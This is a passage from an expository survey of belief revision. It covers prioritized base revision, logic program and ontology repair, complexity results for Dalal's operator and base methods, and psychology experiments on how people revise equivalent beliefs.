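When an emergency occurs, the statute conflicts with the constitution, and the ordinance conflicts with the statute. Safe revision removes the lower-ranked provision from each conflict, so both the statute and the ordinance go and no rule about schools remains. Prioritized base revision considers the provisions from highest rank to lowest. It keeps the constitution, drops the statute, and then keeps the ordinance because nothing that remains contradicts it, so the schools stay open. Which answer is right depends on the legal question of whether an invalid statute can still override an ordinance.

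Suppose the legislature had instead written the statute as two provisions, one about courts and one about schools. Both methods would then drop the provision about courts and keep the one about schools, which overrides the ordinance, so the schools would close. Severability is the legal question of whether the rest of a law stands when part of it is struck down. Lawyers can answer it by looking at how the legislature divided the text or what it intended, but the text's logical consequences alone are not enough.

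### Rules in logic programs

A logic program is a list of rules of the form "this holds if that holds". Its rules can also use "not", which means that the program cannot derive something. Adding a rule can therefore cancel earlier conclusions, and two programs that now give the same answers may give different ones after we add the same rule to both. Two programs are *strongly equivalent* if they give the same answers whatever rules we add to both. This is a form of dynamic equivalence that covers only additions.

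James Delgrande and colleagues (2013) adapted distance-based revision to logic programs. Their method represents each program by a set of models of a special kind, which is the same for all strongly equivalent programs, and selects the models of the new program closest to those of the old one. Binnewies, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs*, object that this method ignores the individual rules.

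In one example, a driver plans to see the New Year fireworks in San Francisco. The driver believes that there will be no fog, and that if there is fog, the city will cancel the fireworks. The forecast then predicts heavy fog. We would expect the driver to conclude that the city will cancel the fireworks, but the distance-based method leaves open whether it will.

The rule "if there is fog, the city will cancel the fireworks" already follows from "there will be no fog". A program with both rules therefore has the same models as a program with only the second, so a revision that uses only the models can't take the fireworks rule into account. Dalal's operator has the same problem in ordinary logic. The old models include some with fireworks and some without, and so do the closest models with fog, so the operator doesn't conclude that the city will cancel the fireworks. Binnewies and colleagues'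 operators instead remove rules from the program. They drop "there will be no fog", keep the other rule, and conclude that the city will cancel the fireworks.

Binnewies and colleagues give a second example, about roadworks, with the same form as the device example. The distance-based method again keeps a conclusion after the only reason for it has gone. They also note that contraction is hard to define using models here. In ordinary logic we can contract by p using a revision by ¬p, but a logic program has no negation. Removing rules from a list avoids this problem.

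### Repairing ontologies

An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of a domain, with sentences called *axioms* that state how its categories are related. The medical ontology SNOMED has more than half a million axioms. At one time they implied that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Zendron and Peñaloza use this error in *Guiding Interactive Ontology Repair Through Prolific and Relevant Axioms* to explain why engineers need automated help.

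Engineers usually remove such an error by kernel contraction, though they call the kernels *justifications*. A justification is a minimal set of axioms that implies the error, and engineers delete at least one axiom from each. A minimal repair deletes no more axioms than necessary, so the axioms left form a remainder.

Deleting whole axioms can lose too much. In an example from Baader, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms*, an ontology contains these two axioms:

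- Every professor works for a university and is enrolled at a university.
- Everyone enrolled at a university is a student.

Together the axioms imply that professors are students. The first axiom is the faulty one, but deleting it also deletes the correct information that professors work for universities.

In their 2025 workshop paper on a way for experts to guide repairs, Zendron and Peñaloza first put the ontology into a *normal form* in which every axiom is short and simple. This splits the axiom about professors in two, which changes the repair.

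| How the ontology states the information | What the engineer does | What remains about professors |
|---|---|---|
| One axiom | deletes it | nothing |
| Two axioms, one on work and one on enrollment | deletes the one on enrollment | They work for universities. |
| One axiom | weakens it | They work for universities. |

The axiom about work is not in any justification for the error, so after the split no minimal repair removes it. The normal form therefore rewrites {a ∧ b} as {a, b}. Unlike prime implicates, it doesn't replace a person's other sentences with conclusions drawn from them, so it would not turn Bob's base into Abe's.

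The last row shows Baader and colleagues' own solution, which replaces the faulty axiom with a weaker one. This violates Hansson's inclusion postulate because the weaker sentence wasn't on the list. Meyer's weakening turns a ∧ b into a → b, but this one keeps b, so it would preserve the information that the bird in the trap came from Sweden.

*Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) compares weakening with deletion on existing life-science ontologies and concludes that weakening can preserve most of the original knowledge without raising the complexity of the task. However, Baader and colleagues show that one round of weakening may not be enough. Suppose a knowledge base lists a and b, and we want to give up b. We might weaken b to a → b, which doesn't imply b by itself. But a is still on the list, so b still follows and we have to weaken again. Baader and colleagues prove that the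 process always ends, though it may take exponentially many rounds.

There may also be no best repair. Take the fixed rules that every human has a human parent and that anything with a human parent is human, and the single fact that Ann is human. If we give up that fact, we can still keep the claim that Ann has a parent, or the stronger claim that she has a parent who has a parent, or an even longer chain. Every finite repair stops at some length, so another repair always keeps more. Deleting whole axioms avoids this problem, because a finite list has only finitely many subsets.

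Bernard, Kutz and Troquard's *Making Axiom Weakening Work in SROIQ* extends axiom weakening to the logic behind OWL 2 DL, a widely used ontology language. That logic restricts how axioms may combine, so an engineer can't always add a weaker axiom, even if it is true.

The result can also depend on the order of the steps. Li and Lambrix (2024), in *Repairing Networks of EL⊥ Ontologies using Weakening and Completing*, weaken an axiom of the form "every A is a B" by replacing A with a narrower category or B with a broader one. Suppose an ontology has the wrong axiom "every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand", and elsewhere classes amputations of a hand as operations on the hand. The method can then suggest "every amputation of a finger is an operation on the hand", which is true. The suggestion depends on the other axioms, so if the engineer removes other wrong axioms first, the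 method has fewer categories to work with and may find fewer replacements. If she leaves them in until the end, it may find more, but an expert has more suggestions to check and more errors may get through.

All these methods need a subject expert. A single error can have exponentially many repairs, and Zendron and Peñaloza stress that logic can't determine which of them describes the domain correctly. They propose showing the expert one justification at a time and asking which of its axioms is wrong. To save the expert's time, the program first protects axioms that the expert vouches for and those on which many other conclusions depend. Short axioms help because an expert can judge "every professor is enrolled at a university" more easily than a long definition that contains it.

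### How hard the calculation is

With n atoms there are 2ⁿ models, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. Problems in the class P have *polynomial* algorithms, whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Nebel illustrates the difference with an imagined computer a million times faster than the present one. In the same time, it could handle inputs a thousand times as large if a method takes n² steps on an input of size n, but only about 20 units larger if the method takes 2ⁿ steps.

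NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Testing whether a set of sentences is consistent is in NP, since a single model proves that it is. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Testing whether one sentence follows from others is in coNP, since a single counterexample proves that it doesn't. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there. Most computer scientists believe that the complete problems of NP and coNP have no polynomial-time algorithms.

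Revision is at least as hard as testing a sentence for consistency under any method that satisfies the basic postulates. Nebel proves this by revising the base {φ} by a tautology and asking whether φ follows from the result. The answer is yes if φ is consistent, because the tautology changes nothing, and no if φ is inconsistent, because the Consistency postulate requires a consistent result.

We can compare methods by supposing that a program, called a *solver*, answers any NP question in a single step, and asking what else we need to decide whether a sentence s follows after revision.

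**Simple base revision.** To show that s does not follow, we need only one remainder that fails to imply s together with the news. Checking that a set is a remainder takes one question to the solver to confirm that the set is consistent with the news, and one for each omitted sentence to confirm that adding it back would cause a contradiction. Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that we can check with a solver in this way. Simple base revision is complete for this class, because even with the solver we still have to search among the remainders. Ranking the sentences doesn't make the problem easier if even two of them can share a level.

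When each level contains one sentence, there is only one remainder, and finding it takes one question per sentence. One more question settles whether s follows, so a list of 1,000 sentences takes 1,001 questions. Deciding whether s follows under this method is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that need only a polynomial number of steps and questions.

To decide whether a sentence s follows from a revision by Dalal's operator, we first find the smallest number of atoms on which a model of the old beliefs and a model of the news differ. With 1,000 atoms, binary search finds this number in about ten queries to an NP oracle, and one more query settles whether s follows. The problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ[O(log n)], the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a number of such queries that grows only logarithmically with the input size.

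In general, Dalal's operator needs the fewest questions and simple base revision is the hardest of the three. The order changes for Horn logic, where consistency is easy to check. The method with one sentence per level becomes polynomial, taking at most about n² steps. Simple base revision is coNP-complete because it must still search among remainders, and Dalal's operator becomes no easier.

Dalal's operator is easier to compute when the new information is short. Short information mentions only a few atoms, which leaves only a few relevant cases, so a fixed number of calls to the solver is enough. The base methods don't get easier, because we can store a long formula χ in the base as t → χ and then revise by t alone.

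These classes describe the worst case, and Nebel notes that all of these problems could be solved in polynomial time if P equals NP. Solvers have improved greatly since he called the general problem "hopelessly infeasible" in 1996, so methods that need only a modest number of solver calls are more practical than he suggested.

### How long the revised list becomes

A system that revises its beliefs also has to store the result. This is easy when each level has only one sentence, because the new base consists of some of the old sentences and the new information.

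Simple base revision can produce a huge number of remainders. In an example from Nebel's *Base Revision Operations and Schemes*, the base is {p₁, …, pₘ, q₁, …, qₘ} and the news is that exactly one of each pair pᵢ and qᵢ is true. Each remainder keeps one sentence from every pair, so there are 2ᵐ of them. Twenty pairs give more than a million remainders, and joining them with "or" would produce a very long sentence. In this case the system can store the news alone, because the remainders joined this way add nothing to it.

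There is probably no such shortcut in general. Marco Cadoli and colleagues proved in 1995 that the results of simple base revision can't always be written in a short form unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is an infinite series of increasingly hard classes, starting with those above. A collapse would mean that all the classes from some level on are the same, which theorists consider very unlikely. Their theorem holds even if we allow extra atoms and unlimited time to look for the short form. For Dalal's operator, a short form always exists if we allow extra atoms, but almost certainly not always if we use only the original ones.

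Ktari and Boujelben describe a stricter rule that keeps only the sentences found in every remainder. It always gives a short list, but it is no easier to compute than simple base revision and loses more information. If the base is {p ∧ r, q ∧ r} and the news is that p and q are not both true, simple base revision keeps r, since both remainders imply it, while the stricter rule keeps only the news.

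Nebel also describes *cut revision*, which goes down the levels until it reaches one that conflicts with the news, then discards that level and everything below it. In general it is in the same complexity class as Dalal's operator, and for Horn logic it is even faster than the method with one sentence per level. It is also the least sensitive to syntax of the base methods he compares. For example, Abe and Bob could write down a conclusion at the same level as its weakest premise without affecting later revisions. However, cut revision also discards low-ranked beliefs that have nothing to do with the news.

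### Practical reasons to keep a list

The computational advantage of lists depends on a strict order of priority and is greatest in Horn logic. A list with many ties in priority is harder to revise than a set of models under Dalal's rule, and the result may be too long to write down.

A stronger practical reason to rank sentences rather than models is that a hundred sentences need only a hundred places in an order, whereas there are too many models to rank by hand. Nebel proved that every revision satisfying all eight AGM postulates can be generated from a ranked list with one sentence per level. A theorist who thinks revision is about possible worlds can therefore accept the list as shorthand for an ordering of those worlds, although some orderings need a long list.

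Almeida and Casals point out that AGM requires a reasoner to have preferences but offers little advice on how to get them from users, data or experts. Lists make this easier because people can attach information to each sentence, such as when it was entered, where it came from, or whether it is a fact or a rule. Baader and colleagues, for example, let an engineer mark carefully written axioms as fixed and leave automatically generated data open to change. An expert can also look at three short axioms and say which one is wrong, which she can't do with a set of models.

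These benefits depend on how people write the list. Long axioms need splitting before anyone ranks or deletes them, as the professor example showed. A program that stores its own conclusions should mark them as derived, as Doyle's reason maintenance system does.

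## Experiments on how people revise equivalent beliefs

Arguments about Abe and Bob often rest on what it seems natural for them to believe. Elio and Pelletier (1994), in *The Effect of Syntactic Form on Simple Belief Revisions and Updates*, tested judgments of this kind on 120 students at the University of Alberta. Each student read four short lists of beliefs, each followed by news. Half the students saw letters and nonsense syllables, and the other half saw science-fiction stories, such as one in which any ancient ruin with a force field is inhabited by aliens called Pylons. Elio and Pelletier told the students that the world had not changed between the list and the news, and that neither was more reliable than the other. For each problem, the students chose one of three outcomes, in all of which the news was accepted.

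### Two problems that mirror each other

The first problem used *modus ponens*, the inference from p → q and p to q. The list contained all three sentences, and the new information was ¬q. The second problem used *modus tollens*, the inference from p → q and ¬q to ¬p. Its list also contained all three sentences, and the new information was p. In the table, "the plain statement" is p in the first problem and ¬q in the second.

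| Outcome chosen | Modus ponens, letters | Modus ponens, stories | Modus tollens, letters | Modus tollens, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule, give up the plain statement | 25% | 14% | 34% | 17% |
| Reject the rule, be unsure about the plain statement | 38% | 29% | 38% | 54% |
| Reject the rule, keep the plain statement | 37% | 57% | 28% | 29% |

The two lists are not equivalent in the sense that matters for Abe and Bob, although Elio and Pelletier call the problems logically equivalent. The first list is true only when p and q are both true, and the second only when both are false. Replacing p with ¬q and q with ¬p turns one problem into the other, and simple base revision and Dalal's operator both treat problems related in this way alike. If people revised differently on the two problems, that would count against both operators as descriptions of people, but it would not test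 whether syntax is irrelevant.

With letters, the students treated the two problems much the same. With stories, most kept the plain statement in the first problem, and most became unsure about it in the second. Elio and Pelletier suggest that the students read the rule as causal. The lack of a force field seems to explain why no Pylons live in the ruin, so when the force field turns up, the explanation fails and their absence is in doubt. If so, the students gave up a belief along with its apparent reason. But the list gave the absence of Pylons as a fact and derived the absence of a force field from it, so readers can evidently supply reasons that a list wasn't meant to give.

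### One belief in two wordings

The other two problems did use equivalent sentences. One list contained p ↔ q, worded as "if and only if", and the other contained (p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q). The new information in both cases was p.

| After learning p | "If and only if", letters | "If and only if", stories | "Or", letters | "Or", stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the link and believe q | 68% | 70% | 60% | 44% |
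| Reject the link, be unsure about q | 10% | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| Be unsure about both | 22% | 17% | 28% | 41% |

Overall, 69% drew the conclusion q from the first wording and 52% from the second, a statistically significant difference. The news does not contradict either list, so AGM, simple base revision and Dalal's operator all require the first row whichever wording is used. The result therefore counts against all three as descriptions of how people revise beliefs and gives no reason to prefer one over another. The difference probably arises because people find "or" sentences hard to understand, an explanation Elio and Pelletier also consider.

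Many students missed the conclusion even in the easier wording, although Elio and Pelletier (1997) note in *Belief Change as Propositional Update* that 98% of people draw it in an ordinary deduction test. They suggest that people may not combine new information with what they already know in the way they combine premises presented together.

### Giving up rules

The 1997 paper reports five experiments, the first of which reanalyzes the answers to the mirror-image problems. In 22% of the answers, people kept the rule. Random choice would have produced 33%, since two of the three outcomes rejected the rule, so people did prefer to give up rules, but less strongly than it seems from the 22% alone.

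In the second experiment, 43 students solved the versions with letters and had five options.

| Outcome chosen | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule, reject the plain statement | 23% | 26% |
| Reject the rule, be unsure about the plain statement | 12% | 16% |
| Reject the rule, keep the plain statement | 35% | 12% |
| Reject both | 14% | 2% |
| Be unsure about both | 16% | 44% |

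Dalal's operator gives the third outcome in both problems, because it changes only the atom that the news is about. Simple base revision gives the last outcome in both, because the rule and the plain statement tie. The most popular answer agrees with Dalal's operator in one problem and with simple base revision in the other.

The third experiment comes closest to the question about equivalent bases. Its 35 participants read lists such as c → h, h → m and c, from which h and m follow. Some lists also stated these conclusions and others omitted them, so the two kinds were logically equivalent. The new information was ¬h. If every listed sentence counts as basic, simple base revision keeps m when the list includes it and loses it otherwise. Dalal's operator keeps both c and m in either case.

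Listing the conclusions made no difference. In all, 81% of the answers left m uncertain (52% rejected c → h and 29% rejected c), and only 14% matched the answer of Dalal's operator. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may pay more attention to which beliefs depend on which than to how many truth values change. Nebel thinks a problem-solving system should treat the voltage of the defective device this way, and Doyle's program works the same way. The problems did mark the conclusions with phrases like "so you conclude", so readers could tell that these beliefs were derived. An experiment with 35 people could also have missed a small effect.

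### Minimal change

The last two experiments compared people's answers with four definitions of minimal change: Dalal's, Satoh's, and two by Alexander Borgida and Andreas Weber. All four select models of the news that are close to models of the old beliefs. In the fourth experiment, the 120 students from the first experiment solved five problems with two options each. One problem was the disputed case of {a, b}. The listed beliefs were that A is true and that B is true, and the news was that at least one of them is false, possibly both.

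Dalal's operator and simple base revision both conclude that exactly one of the two claims is true. In the experiment, 12% chose this answer, and 88% chose the one that repeated the news and so left open that both are false. Simple base revision gives the more popular answer when the knowledge base is {a ∧ b}, but nobody in the experiment saw the two claims joined in one sentence, so we can't tell whether joining them would have changed people's answers. The words "possibly both" may also have pushed people toward the more popular answer.

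On every problem, between 78% and 94% chose the option that restated the news. They may have thought that the news replaced the old beliefs, so in the fifth experiment 43 other students had four options and clearer instructions to consider both the old beliefs and the news. Dalal's answer still attracted only 7% to 21% of them. On four of the six problems, the most popular choice was to be unsure about every atom on which the old beliefs and the news left any conflict. In the case of {a, b}, 51% chose to be unsure about A and unsure about B, which drops even the information that A and B are not both true. Elio and Pelletier conjecture that people used this answer as shorthand for a more complicated state of uncertainty. They conclude that people followed none of the four definitions, but that their experiments do not settle whether sentences or models represent beliefs better.

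### Form, plausibility and context

People might give up a rule more readily than a plain statement because it is a conditional, or because it is less plausible. Politzer and Carles (2001) tested these explanations separately in two experiments in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*. In the first, 80 business students in Paris read claims by two informants on an alien planet. For example, one informant said that Klingons and Bagors do not both live in a particular city, and the other said that Klingons live there. The students then found Bagors in the city. They questioned the compound claim more often than the plain one whether it used "if", "or" or "not both", although the difference for "or" fell just short of significance. Politzer and Carles suggest that a compound claim has more places where it can be wrong. The students also preferred doubting a claim to denying it, by 78% to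 17%.

The second experiment varied plausibility. Thirty-six psychology students read pairs of rules with the same consequent, such as "If the teacher is absent, the lecture will be canceled" and "If a chair is lacking, the lecture will be canceled". When told that the lecture took place, they questioned the implausible rules 91% of the time and the plausible ones 44% of the time. Both rules have the form p → q, so form alone can't explain which rules people give up.

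How people revise their beliefs also depends on how they reach the contradiction. Hasson and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Why Believability Cannot Explain Belief Revision*, asked 32 students which was more believable, a rule or a plain statement. With no further information, 19 leaned toward the plain statement and 4 toward the rule. When they also read a fact and had to work out for themselves that it conflicted with the two claims, 17 leaned toward the rule and 9 toward the plain statement. In the earlier studies, the experimenters had pointed out or arranged every conflict in advance, so participants could choose without working anything out. In a further experiment, people explained their choices, and those who drew a conclusion from the rule and the fact together strongly favored the rule, presumably because they had just relied on it.

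The order of the claims also mattered. In the modus ponens problems, students favored the rule if they read it first and leaned slightly toward the plain statement if they read that first. A belief base is an unordered set, so even the most syntactic theories of revision don't account for this effect.

### Explanations and postulates

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) asked 62 people to explain why a rule and a fact had led to a false prediction. Of the explanations they could classify, 83% implied that the rule was wrong, often because it had an exception. For example, worried people may find it hard to concentrate unless they have good ways of coping. A second group of 60 received such explanations from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions changed the rule or several statements at once.

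Vasileiou and colleagues call changes to rules non-minimal because rules carry more information than single facts, though they acknowledge that base revision treats changing a rule and changing a fact as equally good. Their third experiment, with another 60 people, tests minimality better because it replaced each general rule with several specific instances. One change was enough to restore consistency in the two simpler types of problem, but people made 2.14 and 2.87 changes on average. In the third type, where at most two were needed, they made 3.81. Giving up several instances can be sensible, though, because the explanation was itself new information. If coping strategies undermine the rule for one worried person, they undermine it for the others.

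In *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, Baker (2022) tested the AGM postulates. Baker split each one into a premise and a conclusion, put both into English and asked 35 people online to rate their plausibility. Only 9% of the answers accepted a premise and rejected its conclusion. This rate could be low simply because people found most of the sentences plausible, so Baker also tested whether accepting the premise was associated with accepting the conclusion. The evidence of an association was strong for Consistency, weaker for Inclusion and Subexpansion, and absent for Extensionality, the rule that logically equivalent new information has equivalent effects.

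The result for Extensionality is weak evidence about the rule, because only 13 of the 35 participants accepted the premise that the two pieces of news were equivalent. Of those 13, 9 rejected the conclusion. (The thesis prints 19, but its totals imply 9.) Participants also rated descriptions of revisions, which is a different task from revising their own beliefs.

### What people do and what they should do

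Defenders of AGM can set all these results aside. According to Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, AGM describes rational revision, so real cases that break its postulates are irrational. This is fair for some of the answers. Someone who believes p ↔ q, learns p and remains unsure about q has missed a consequence, even if many other people miss it too.

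But theorists also argue from cases. They reject a theory because it makes someone keep a belief about the voltage, or lose one about Ms. Smith, and they expect readers to agree. Elio and Pelletier observe that even theorists with no interest in human performance sometimes appeal to human rationality for support. If a few logicians' judgments about such cases are evidence, so are the judgments of many other people who have understood the question. A survey can show that an allegedly obvious judgment is not widely shared, though it can't make the majority right. It can also reveal that people respond to something a theory leaves out, as the third experiment of 1997 did with dependence between beliefs. An accurate description of how people revise their beliefs is enough for a program that has to predict what its user will believe, which is the concern of Vasileiou and colleagues.

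None of these studies varied which of two equivalent sets of sentences a person holds as basic. An experimenter could test this by randomly dividing people into two groups. The first would read that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms. Smith will vote for it. The second would read that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Everyone would then answer questions about the party, the vote and whether the two agree, to confirm that both groups have the same beliefs. Finally, they would learn that the party will oppose the subsidy and say whether Ms. Smith will vote for it, will vote against it, or might do either.

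Simple base revision predicts that the first group will say "for" and the second "against". Dalal's operator predicts "for" in both groups, and any model-based theory that satisfies the irrelevance of syntax predicts the same answer from both if both groups order the models in the same way. The experiment would need to vary the order of the sentences, because Hasson and Johnson-Laird found that order matters. It would also need a check beforehand that people find the claim about the vote and the claim about party loyalty equally plausible, because Politzer and Carles found a large effect of plausibility.

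If the groups differed, the reason might be that they read the lists as hints about where the beliefs came from. A second version could test this by telling both groups that everything came from a single newspaper report. If the difference disappeared, the division into sentences probably mattered only as evidence about sources. If it remained, people would be treating the list itself as a reason to keep some beliefs and give up others.
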